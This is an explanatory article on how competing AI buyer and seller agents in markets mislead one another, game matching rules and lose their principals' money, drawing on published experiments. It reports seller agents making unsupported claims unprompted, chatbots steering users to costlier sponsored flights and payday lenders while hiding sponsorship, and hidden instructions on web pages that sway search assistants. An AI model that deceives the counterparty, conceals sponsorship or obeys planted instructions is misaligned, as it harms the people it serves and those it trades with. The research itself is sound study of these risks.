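# Manipulation and gaming among competing AI agents in markets

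## What counts as winning an order with a bad deal?

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that works toward a goal over many steps with little supervision. A buyer agent searches, negotiates and pays on a buyer's behalf, and a seller agent writes listings, makes offers and sets prices for a seller. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal, and the principal gains or loses from the agent's deals.

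Such trade exists but is small. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for purchases, to a limited group of American subscribers. Users must still confirm every purchase, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and the research firm eMarketer expects agents to complete $1.44 billion of American online retail sales from start to finish this year.

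An agent can win an order because its offer is the best available. It can also win by misleading the agent on the other side, by exploiting how a market matches orders to sellers, or by giving away its principal's money to close the sale. A single small order is enough to tell these apart.

### One order, from search to payment

Suppose a woman with coeliac disease asks her agent to order dinner, which must include a gluten-free main course. Her agent searches a catalogue for restaurants and messages some of them to ask about menus and prices. The restaurants' agents reply with offers, each with a list of dishes and a price. Her agent chooses one offer and pays. At first, her agent does not know which restaurants can serve her or for how much, and the restaurants do not know how much she would spend, so most of what each side learns comes from the other side's agent.

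Between the search and the payment, a matching rule determines which restaurant gets the order. This rule may be the ranking of search results, the order in which offers arrive, the rule of an auction, or the buyer agent's own way of choosing. Several of these can operate at once, so a restaurant that the search leaves out cannot win, however good its dinner. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) sorts the technical standards that companies have published for agents by the problem each one addresses. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent reach a service, x402 lets it pay, and ERC-8004 covers its identity and past conduct. None of them determines who gets a resource when many agents want the same one.

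Each side also has a reservation price, which is the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would accept. A side's surplus is its gain from the deal, which is value minus price for the buyer and price minus cost for the seller. If a dinner costs a restaurant $15 to make and the buyer values it at $40, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the price determines how they split the $25 difference.

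Researchers usually give agents these limits as numbers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the buyer agent a budget and the seller agent a wholesale cost, and told both to refuse any deal outside them. A budget is a looser limit than a reservation price, though. In some runs the budget was 120% of the retail price, and few people with $1,200 to spend would willingly pay all of it for a $1,000 phone.

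For the buyer's side of the account there is a compact formula, which comes from Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market of restaurants, contractors and their customers:

U = V × F − P

U is the buyer's utility from a deal in dollars, V is the value to her of having her need met, and P is the price. F equals 1 if the deal includes everything she required and 0 otherwise. Buying nothing gives a utility of zero. The all-or-nothing F is harsh, since most diners would get some value from a meal that lacked one side dish, but it suits a buyer who cannot eat what arrives.

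Say that she values the dinner at $40 and three restaurants reply.

| Seller | Price | Meets the need? | Order of reply | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $22 | Yes | Second | 40 × 1 − 22 = 18 |
| B | $20 | No gluten-free main course | Third | 40 × 0 − 20 = −20 |
| C | $30 | Yes | First | 40 × 1 − 30 = 10 |

A buyer agent with accurate information that compares all three offers picks A. B can win only if the buyer agent uses the wrong value for F, so B's agent writes that the kitchen has a gluten-free menu. The buyer agent accepts the claim, calculates 40 − 20 = 20, and finds B $2 better than A. The woman pays $20 for a dinner she cannot eat, which leaves her $20 worse off than if she had ordered nothing and $38 worse off than with A.

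C's agent can win the order without lying. It replies first, and the buyer agent has a first-proposal bias, which means it tends to accept the first offer it receives without comparing later ones. The buyer agent pays C's $30. The woman gets the dinner she asked for at a price below her limit, and she would probably call it a good deal. Her receipt won't show that she lost $8 because her agent didn't wait for A.

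A fourth restaurant, D, has a dinner that meets the need and costs $15 to make. D's agent opens at $24, lowers its price each time the buyer agent pushes, and wins the order at $12. The buyer's utility is 28, higher than any of the other three restaurants could offer her, but D's owner has lost $3.

D's case also shows a limitation of consumer welfare, a common measure and a key one for Bansal and colleagues. Consumer welfare is the sum of the buyers' surpluses over all completed deals in a market, so it leaves out the sellers. A market full of agents like D's, each giving away its owner's stock, would score very well.

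### Who bears the loss

B and C both profit at the expense of the principal on the other side of the deal. Buyers' agents can do the same to sellers, for example by inventing a cheaper rival offer.

D's owner lost out because of his own agent, and the same thing has happened in a real shop. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the evaluation firm Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold them for less than it had paid. Staff talked it into discount codes over the office chat, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. Zhu and colleagues found the same failure in simulated bargaining with models from 2025 and earlier. Their seller agents accepted prices below wholesale cost at rates from 0.3% for OpenAI's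 o4-mini to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Qwen2.5-7B also closed more deals than average, on thin margins, so anyone who judged it by orders won would have rated it a strong seller.

People who took no part in the deal also lose. Restaurant A made the best honest offer of the first three but lost the sale because of B's claim or C's speed. If its dinner costs $15 to make, it lost $7 of surplus.

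Buyers as a group can lose even if every listing is true and every buyer agent compares carefully. Suppose that A raises its price to match C's, and both stay at $30. The best honest offer of those three now gives every customer a utility of 10 instead of 18. When rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, economists call this tacit collusion. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter written for economists, cites experiments in which independent pricing agents reached such prices, as well as evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

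### Manipulation, mistakes and weak bargaining

A bad deal does not prove that anyone cheated, because D's owner can lose the same $3 through a mistake or through manipulation. D's agent may have closed at $12 because it never checked what the dinner cost, which is a mistake. Or the buyer agent may have falsely claimed that another restaurant was offering the same meal for $11, which is manipulation.

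Manipulation here means one agent changes the deal by giving the other false or misleading information, or by deliberately exploiting a flaw in how it chooses. A mistake is when an agent has the information it needs and, without anyone steering it, still acts against its principal's interest. Weak bargaining is milder, because the agent stays within its principal's limits but gives up surplus that a better negotiator would have kept.

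Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) has a good example of weak bargaining. In December 2025, Claude agents traded the personal belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, with no human intervention once the market had opened. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market and carried out the trades from one. In two versions, some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across all items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got an average of $2.68 more for the same item, against a median price of $12. Weaker bargaining can explain such a gap without any trickery. The employees did not notice the gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06.

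Some mistakes start with the principal. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI agent to writing a contract. Neither can cover every case, so the agent has to guess at what was left out. After an intake interview of less than ten minutes, one of the agents in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

The causes are worth separating even when the principal loses the same money, partly because the losses add up differently. Hadfield and Koh argue that agents' errors leave market prices roughly sound as long as each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. For example, one agent might pay a little too much for dinner while another wrongly passes up the restaurant. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, whether they come from a shared bias or from a third party who manipulates the agents' choices. B's false claim,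 for instance, draws every buyer agent that trusts it toward B.

The line between a buyer's mistake and a seller's gaming is not always clear, and C is a borderline case. If C's offer arrives first merely because C has a fast computer, the buyer agent made a mistake. If C's agent sends hasty, expensive offers because it has found that first offers win, it is gaming the matching rule. Its messages could be identical in both cases. Zhu and colleagues encountered a similar case. Some of their seller agents asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyer agents answered, although their instructions told them not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The sellers then set their offers at that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers accepted. The sellers did not need to lie. This looks most like a seller agent learning, within one conversation, to exploit a buyer's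 weak bargaining, but a reader could reasonably call it manipulation.

### Four kinds of evidence

In planted manipulation, researchers write the misleading text themselves and test whether buyer agents fall for it. For example, Bansal and colleagues added fake awards and invented customer reviews to restaurant descriptions, then compared the payments with those under honest descriptions. Because the researchers know exactly what they changed, they can cleanly measure how easily buyer agents are misled, but they cannot show that any seller agent would have written such text.

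Spontaneous manipulation is misleading conduct that an agent produces when it has a goal but no instruction to deceive, so a test for it has to let the seller agent write its own text. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) told seller agents only to get their product, a data-gathering tool, selected more often. They showed each agent a real sample of its tool's output, which let them count its unsupported claims, meaning those the sample contradicted. They also ran every tool on every question in advance, so they could measure how much the buyer lost by choosing the wrong one. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, allows a similar check because it stores the condition a seller states, such as "like new", separately from the item's recorded condition.

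Evidence of this sort comes closest to what a shopkeeper would get by giving an agent the listings and asking for more sales, but it still depends on the market the researchers built. Tang and colleagues held prices equal and hid vendor names and usage counts from the buyers, which isolates the effect of the text but also removes the reputations that protect buyers in an ordinary shop. The wording of the goal also matters. Telling an agent to beat a particular rival pushes it harder than telling it to be chosen more often, so results from the two should not be pooled.

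Other experiments train the model itself, rewarding it for winning and then testing whether it deceives more than before. El and Zou did this, and Tang and colleagues summarize their finding that models trained to win sales or votes become more deceptive. This suggests that commercial pressure could make models more deceptive, but the experiments don't measure how many companies train their AI sellers this way.

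Other evidence comes from real trade, where people have their own reasons to push an agent and do things no experimenter thought of. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the shop's second phase, says that simulations "only get you so far". With newer models and better tools, the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks, but staff who set out to trick the agent still found ways. Real trade is also harder to control than a simulation. The shop changed its models, tools and instructions as it went, so nobody can say for certain which change helped. Project Deal was better controlled, with models assigned at random in two of its runs, but its participants were volunteers from a single company.

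Few, if any, larger samples exist yet. Around Black Friday 2026, agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers that the fraud-prevention firm Accertify studied, but they made well under 1% of all purchases, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Those figures cover only buying agents, not how often the seller was also an agent.

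## Why can a bad deal be the winning move?

Restaurant B, whose agent falsely claimed it had a gluten-free menu, may well get an angry complaint. The claim can still be profitable, depending on how many extra orders it brings in, what each order earns, and how much a complaint costs.

### When exaggeration pays

Take a seller whose agent has one goal, to be selected. An honest listing wins a given buyer with probability h and an inflated one with probability w. The seller earns a margin m on each sale. With probability q somebody catches the exaggeration, and the seller then suffers a penalty L, which could be a fine, a refund, removal from the marketplace or the loss of future customers. For each buyer who considers the listing, honesty earns h × m on average and exaggeration earns w × m − q × L. Exaggeration therefore pays when

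(w − h) × m > q × L

Suppose h is 10%, w is 30% and m is $10. Out of 100 buyers, the honest listing wins 10 orders and earns $100, while the inflated one wins 30 and earns $300, so the exaggeration adds $2 per buyer. If q is 5%, the penalty must exceed $40 to make honesty the better choice. Requiring B to refund the $20 price of its dinner when caught would not be enough, because refunds would cost B an average of $1 per buyer, half of what the false claim brings in.

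This assumes that someone can catch the claim whether or not a sale follows, as when a marketplace inspects listings at random. If only customers who order can detect it, there are 30 chances to catch it instead of 100. At a 5% detection rate, that means an average of 1.5 penalties, so each would have to exceed about $133 to deter the seller. With random inspections and a 20% detection rate, any penalty above $10 would be enough. In the formula, raising the chance of a penalty is interchangeable with raising its size, but a large penalty does little to deter a seller that can reopen under a new name.

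The gap between h and w can be wide. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put pages for fictitious cameras online and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, to choose between them and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the fictitious cameras 34.0% of the time. When the researchers added hidden instructions for the assistant to the pages, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. The experiment tested planted manipulation of a 2024 product, and hidden instructions are cruder than a false claim about a menu, so we can't use these rates to estimate what exaggeration earns today.

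The formula also takes h and w as given, although both depend on what buyer agents believe and on what rival sellers do.

### Why free claims stop carrying information

An inflated claim wins extra orders only while buyer agents believe it. Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it before acting. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the basic theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed party sends a message and the other party then decides what to do. The message can be informative if the two want nearly the same outcome, but it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

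In their best-known example, the receiver tries to guess a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender knows the number and wants the guess to be too high by some amount b. For both, losses grow faster than the size of the error. If b is 0.1, the most the sender can credibly convey is whether the number is above or below 0.3. If b is 0.25 or more, the receiver should ignore the message.

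A more extreme case is a seller that only wants to be selected, whatever the truth is. Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid studied senders of this type in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020), where the receiver knows what the sender wants. Such a sender always picks the message that gets it the most, so all the messages it uses in equilibrium must be worth the same to it. If the words "gluten-free menu" win more orders than silence, every restaurant will write them, and a buyer agent that understands this learns nothing from them.

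Some honest information can still survive. A restaurant that earns the same on two dishes can credibly tell a coeliac customer which is safe, because it gains nothing by steering her to the wrong one. But it cannot credibly convince her by words alone to order from it rather than from the restaurant next door.

False claims hurt good sellers. Suppose that every restaurant claims to have a gluten-free menu, but only half do. A safe dinner is worth $40 to the woman and an unsafe one nothing, so an order from a random restaurant is worth $20 to her on average, and her agent should not pay more. Restaurant A charges $22 for a safe dinner that costs it $15 to make. It has to cut its price to $20 or less, even though its dinner is worth $40 to her. If only a third of the restaurants could serve her, the average value would be $13.33, which is less than A's cost. A would stop offering the dinner,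 the share of capable restaurants would fall further, and eventually a careful buyer agent would order from nobody.

George Akerlof described this process in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only for an average car, so owners of good cars keep them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Akerlof also listed remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Rules that make agents verify or disclose their claims would serve the same purpose.

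All of this assumes a buyer who knows the seller's motive and discounts its claims accordingly. Language models do so only in part. Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, outside services that a chatbot can call, and found that describing a news plugin in glowing terms did not make models choose it, as the theory predicts. But wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its rivals did work, even without an instruction to select it. If buyer agents believed such claims, there would still be plenty of trade where Akerlof's market would be empty, but the agents would make many bad purchases for their principals, at least until the principals noticed.

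### The sellers' dilemma

A false claim that every buyer agent believes still loses its value when rivals make it too. Imagine two sellers, X and Y, with equally good products, who split 100 orders evenly when both are honest. An inflated claim costs nothing and has a 60% chance of working. If only one seller's claim works, that seller takes all the orders, and otherwise they split them as before. On average, the orders come out like this:

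| | Y stays honest | Y inflates |
|---|---|---|
| X stays honest | X 50, Y 50 | X 20, Y 80 |
| X inflates | X 80, Y 20 | X 50, Y 50 |

X gets 30 more orders by inflating, whatever Y does, and the same is true for Y. So both inflate, and each is back at 50 orders, but now buyers can't trust either listing.

The table is the simplest case of a model by Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*. In the full model, manipulation has a cost c, measured as a share of the whole market's value, and it succeeds with probability p. If both sellers succeed at once, the assistant's answers get worse, some buyers leave, and the market shrinks to a fraction β of its former value. When both manipulate, each ends up with

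1/2 − (1 − β) × p²/2 − c

With p at 0.6, β at 0.8 and c at 0.05, that is 0.414, or about 41 orders for each seller, compared with 50 if both had been honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each seller does better by manipulating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

Sellers who meet again and again have a reason to hold back, since a rival can retaliate. Hu assumes that each stays honest until the other manipulates, and from then on manipulates forever. Let δ be the weight that a seller puts on the next period's profit relative to this period's. Restraint lasts if

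δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β) × p²)

For the numbers above, the threshold is about 0.74. If manipulation is free and does the market no damage, as in the table, the threshold is 1, and any seller that discounts the future at all will manipulate. Manipulation is often close to free. Hu cites an earlier experiment whose attacks cost between $15 and $450 in computing, so even the most expensive attack would cost less than half a percent of a $100,000 profit. The model also makes restraint easier to sustain than it would be in practice, because it assumes each seller sees exactly what its rival did. Real sellers mostly see rankings and traffic and have to guess the cause.

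The formula implies that partly defending a search assistant can lead sellers to start manipulating it. Suppose that manipulation is free, δ is 0.8, and the market loses 60% of its value when both sellers succeed. If manipulation works half the time, the threshold is 0.77, which is below δ, so the sellers hold back. A defence that cuts the success rate to 30% raises the threshold to 0.85, which is above δ, so they manipulate. The defence reduces the profit from manipulating first, but it reduces the mutual damage that follows by more. This requires a market that suffers badly from manipulation and sellers patient enough to care about later losses, so it is more a warning about partial defences than a forecast.

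Hu ran no experiments. The closest test is by Nestaas and colleagues, who asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity, another search assistant, to recommend a product from four competing listings, and varied how many of the four pages contained manipulation. An honest seller gained by joining in, no matter how many others were already manipulating. Yet all of the sellers ended up with fewer recommendations than when everyone was honest. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages were manipulated, which is the sort of damage β represents. The pattern was similar for news plugins, where manipulating meant rewriting the plugin's own description. When one plugin did it, Claude picked that plugin over a neutral one that it otherwise preferred. When several did, it went back to the neutral plugin or chose none.

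Honest promotion fits the table better. Generative engine optimization means writing content so that AI systems select or recommend it, and it can be done without false claims. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite product descriptions and web pages to be more fluent, more authoritative or simpler, or to open with a summary. They measured how much earlier an assistant mentioned the rewritten item. Of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area, only three gave a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most effective rewrite, a summary at the top of a retail listing, moved the item up by 0.36 places on average. Putting an unchanged listing first in the list the model read moved it up by 2.77 places.

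Puerto and colleagues then let more and more of the competing sellers use the same method in retail and video games, the two areas where it had worked best. The gain per seller fell steadily and approached zero when all of them used it. It ended near zero partly because a ranking has only one first place, so the average gain must be about zero when everyone competes for it, whatever the method. The steady decline and the small initial gain are more informative. Nestaas and colleagues counted recommendations, which can fall for every seller at once because an assistant can recommend nothing. This may explain part of the difference between the two results.

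### Paying an agent for closed deals

In all of these cases the seller's agent at least serves its owner. Restaurant D's agent, which sold a $15 dinner for $12, did not, and a reasonable-looking reward can be enough to cause this failure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others, a strong reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may neglect everything the test leaves out. Sometimes the employer does best by paying a flat wage with no bonus.

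Orders are easy to count. Profit is harder to measure because someone has to tell the agent what the dinner cost, and predicting whether the customer will come back is harder still. Suppose a buyer agent has a 40% chance of accepting D's dinner at $24 and a 95% chance at $12. Over 100 buyers, the higher price brings 40 orders and a profit of $360, while the lower price brings 95 orders and a loss of $285. An agent rewarded for the number of orders will choose $12.

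Rewarding profit would fix D's problem but not B's, because a false claim about the menu also raises this month's profit. To fix B's, the reward would somehow have to count the profit lost from customers who never return.

An AI agent's "reward" can be a score during training, a line in its instructions, or the figures a firm uses to decide which agent to keep. Hadfield and Koh argue that even when designers choose the training reward themselves, gaps in it leave them unsure what the finished agent is pursuing. They also point to an old theme in bargaining theory, that a principal often gains by sending someone less desperate for a deal. A bonus for every closed deal makes the agent more desperate for one.

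The share of customers that an agent wins is a poor guide to its quality, even when nobody cheats. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who put factual questions to competing language models and gradually moved towards those that had given them correct answers. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost the same score on the test the questions came from, 27.7 and 27.6. After a stronger model entered the market, DeepSeek received 11.6% of the questions and Llama 5.6%, so a firm that judged them by market share would have thought DeepSeek twice as good. The simulation was small and did not include prices.

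Buyer agents can have the same problem. If their developers count completed purchases as successes, the agents have little reason to reject every offer, even when all of them are bad.

### When someone else pays for the agent

A buyer agent may be free to use because a company earns money from what its user buys. Travel sites already run chatbots that recommend flights and hotels from their own platforms, and OpenAI has started to show advertisements in ChatGPT. An agent funded this way has to satisfy both the user and the company, who want different things.

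Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do in this position. They set up a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt, the standing instructions from the company that runs it, suggested favouring airlines that pay the company a commission. A user then asked for a recommendation between two flights, and the sponsoring airline's flight was almost twice as expensive as the other. They chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not distort the result, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

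Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the average rate was still 21%.

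In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor, and every model at least sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and omitted the sponsored flight's price 21% of the time, mostly in the weaker models. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a check that looked only for false claims would have passed nearly all of these answers.

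One objection is that the models did as they were told, since a chatbot's operator is normally entitled to instruct it. Wu and colleagues anticipated this by wording the sponsorship as a suggestion, and two rewordings made no significant difference. The objection still has some force, because the experiment shows whose interests a model puts first when its operator pressures it, but cannot show that a model would favour a sponsor unprompted.

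The models' behavior in the third experiment is harder to excuse. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Payday lenders offer very expensive short-term loans. Nine of the ten models Wu and colleagues reported on recommended them more than 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time.

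Instructions to put the customer first had uneven effects. Many models improved, but only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in nearly every case, sometimes above 90%, even when the prompt told them to consider only the customer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) replicated the study on twelve models and found that a user request of thirty tokens, or roughly two dozen words, removed the sponsorship effect on every model, except for harmful products. The request helps only users who know they need it.

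### What the incentives leave open

The deterrence inequality gives the profit from a false claim, but it does not predict whether a given model will make one. An agent has to notice the opportunity and be willing to take it, and models differ in both. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which many language models did barely better than guessing on profit-maximization problems. Those tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable, so willingness probably matters more now.

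Models behave very differently under the same instructions. When Tang and colleagues gave seller agents the same one-sentence goal, some models made about ten times as many unsupported claims as others. The payday loans show an even wider gap under a single set of instructions. Models also don't respond to money as the formulas assume. Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1% and 20% of the ticket price and found that most models responded more consistently to the user's loss than to the size of the company's gain. Many recommended the sponsored flight at a high rate whatever the commission was, which looks more like following a hint in the prompt than weighing costs and benefits. Some may have already recommended it so often that a larger commission could not have a measurable effect.

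The incentive also affects which model people choose. In the first example, a model that refuses to exaggerate costs its owner $2 for every buyer who looks at the listing. A shopkeeper who tries three models for a month each and keeps the one with the most orders may end up with the one that exaggerates, without having asked for exaggeration or read the listings closely enough to notice it.

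## How do buyer agents choose, and what can a seller exploit?

How buyer agents choose determines how much a seller gains from a false claim, a fast reply or a good place on the page. Researchers study these choices by building artificial shops, where they add any misleading text themselves, change one thing at a time and count what the agents buy.

### A market with 400 agents

Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft released in October 2025, covers every step from search to payment. In its larger version, 100 buyer agents deal with the agents of 300 businesses. The market covers two trades, Mexican restaurants and building contractors, and all the data are invented. Each restaurant customer wants one to three dishes plus one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent knows the average price of each dish and is instructed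 to meet every requirement at the lowest price. Bansal and colleagues set the value of a met need at twice the average price, so a customer who pays the average price gains as much as the business receives.

They compared the agents with four simple rules, each applied to the whole market:

- pick at random among the businesses that have the right items
- pick the cheapest of those businesses, ignoring the extras
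- pick at random among the businesses that meet every requirement
- pick the cheapest business that meets every requirement, which gives the highest possible consumer welfare

Each experiment ran five times. In the easier version, called perfect search, each buyer agent started with the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare and beat random choice among businesses that met every requirement. In the harder version, the agents had to write their own queries and page through the results ten at a time. All the commercial models did worse but still beat both rules that ignored the extras.

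The open models varied more. OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20b did better than the company's older GPT-4o in the restaurant market. Qwen3-14b hardly worked. It often stopped before paying, or bought from one business after another with no apparent criterion.

### Why more search results made things worse

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell for every model they tested, even though an agent can read a hundred results in the time a person takes to read three. In the restaurant market it fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model could do. According to their chart on Microsoft's website, total welfare with Sonnet 4 dropped from about $1,800 to $600, or from $18 to $6 per customer, when the best possible was about $22 per customer.

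Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its welfare fell too. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting many unsuitable businesses fills the agent's working memory with irrelevant messages. It also makes the first proposals to arrive more likely to be poor, which harms an agent that tends to accept the first proposal it receives.

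Extra options are worth little to an agent that takes the first offer it receives. Suppose that suitable dinners cost anything from $15 to $35, with all prices equally likely. The first offer costs $25 on average, the cheapest of three costs $20, and the cheapest of nine costs $17. An agent that compares offers saves another $3 on average by hearing from nine restaurants instead of three, but an agent that takes the first offer pays an average of $25 either way. If some of the additional restaurants can't serve the customer, the agent that takes the first offer does worse than it did with fewer options.

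Bansal and colleagues call their result a paradox of choice, which usually means that people choose badly when they have too many good options. In this experiment, most of the extra options were bad. The researchers created 300 businesses for 100 customers but built only about three around any one customer's order, and they designed the orders so that a meal tailored to one customer would not satisfy another. Most of the other 97 search results were therefore probably useless to that customer. The experiment is good evidence that agents from 2025 coped badly with noisy search results, but weaker evidence about a city with forty decent Mexican restaurants, where a longer list would include more good options.

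A seller can profit from appearing in searches it doesn't match. A restaurant that adds dishes it rarely serves to its description will appear in more search results, and some of the agents that contact it will buy.

### The first offer

Bansal and colleagues also found that agents favored the first proposal to arrive. Leaving out Qwen3-14b, which rarely managed to pay, agents chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the line of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each chose it every time under some conditions. In most cases, agents chose the third proposal at most 7% of the time.

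The researchers conclude from these figures that replying first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. But GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% in the contractor market, only a 4.5-fold advantage. The ratios are also imprecise. Most of the published shares, such as 93.3%, 86.7% and 6.7%, are multiples of one fifteenth, so each model probably made about 15 choices in each market. If so, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal nine times and the third twice, and one more choice of the third would have cut the ratio from 4.5 to 3.

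The evidence for the preference itself is stronger. Even the weakest preference, GPT-4.1's, is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that picked at random among three proposals would choose the first at least nine times out of 15 only about 3% of the time.

It is less clear whether the bias harmed the buyers. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a separate test of list position, but they do not say whether the competing proposals in the test of arrival order were identical too. If they were, an agent that took the first one lost nothing and saved time, so the test did not measure any harm. Their warning that speed will matter more than quality and price would then be an inference about what agents would do with unequal offers. That inference is reasonable, since an agent that pays before the second proposal arrives cannot know whether it is better.

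The damage seems to have been limited, at least with perfect search. In that setting, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than random choice among suitable businesses, which would be hard without comparing prices. Agents may compare businesses before requesting a formal proposal, since they can ask about menus and prices in ordinary messages and then request a proposal only from the business they prefer. The first proposal would then often come from the best business.

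Restaurant C replied first and charged $30 for a dinner that A sold for $22. It could exploit an agent that pays without comparing offers. C would then gain more from replying faster than from improving its food, and it would have little reason to match A's price. A market could require agents to wait for several offers before paying.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. In a talk about the project, Bansal called the results "early findings". Buyer agents that wait longer before accepting an offer may already exist, and testing for them would be easy because Microsoft has published the simulation's code.

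### What a place on the page is worth

To measure how much a bias harms the buyer, an experiment has to let the favoured offer be worse than its rivals. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mock online shop called ACES. A buyer agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the basket. It is told to choose something that would suit a typical person, rather than a particular customer.

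The listings came from Amazon and covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each kind, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, as well as which products carried a "Sponsored" label, an "Overall Pick" label or a low-stock warning. Randomizing let them separate the effect of a top position from the quality of the products that usually occupy it.

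They then estimated how each model weighed these features, using a standard statistical method for studying choices, the conditional logit. It gives every product j a score U, to which each feature adds or subtracts something, and the chance that the agent chooses the product is

exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8))

Price enters the score as its logarithm times a negative number, β_price. If some advantage adds β to the score, the seller can multiply its price by

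exp(−β / β_price)

and be chosen exactly as often as before. For Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.060 and β_price is −1.623. The multiplier is exp(0.653), or about 1.92, so a seller with the label could charge 92% more. A $20 mousepad could cost about $38 and sell as well as it did without the label.

The table applies the same calculation to other advantages, showing how much more each would let a seller charge without losing orders, according to Allouah and colleagues.

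| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures are extrapolations. About two thirds of the random price changes fell between a 26% cut and a 35% rise, so the researchers seldom saw what an agent did when a price doubled. But even much smaller premiums waste the buyer's money, and the preference in this experiment was strong enough to make an agent pay 30% more for an identical product because of its place on the page.

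The models all favoured the top row but differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Sellers therefore can't buy one position that is best for every buyer agent, and a position that works may stop working when the model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

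Agents favour certain positions even without pictures. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list of products, the form in which many agents would receive a catalogue. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce this bias in either format. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained.

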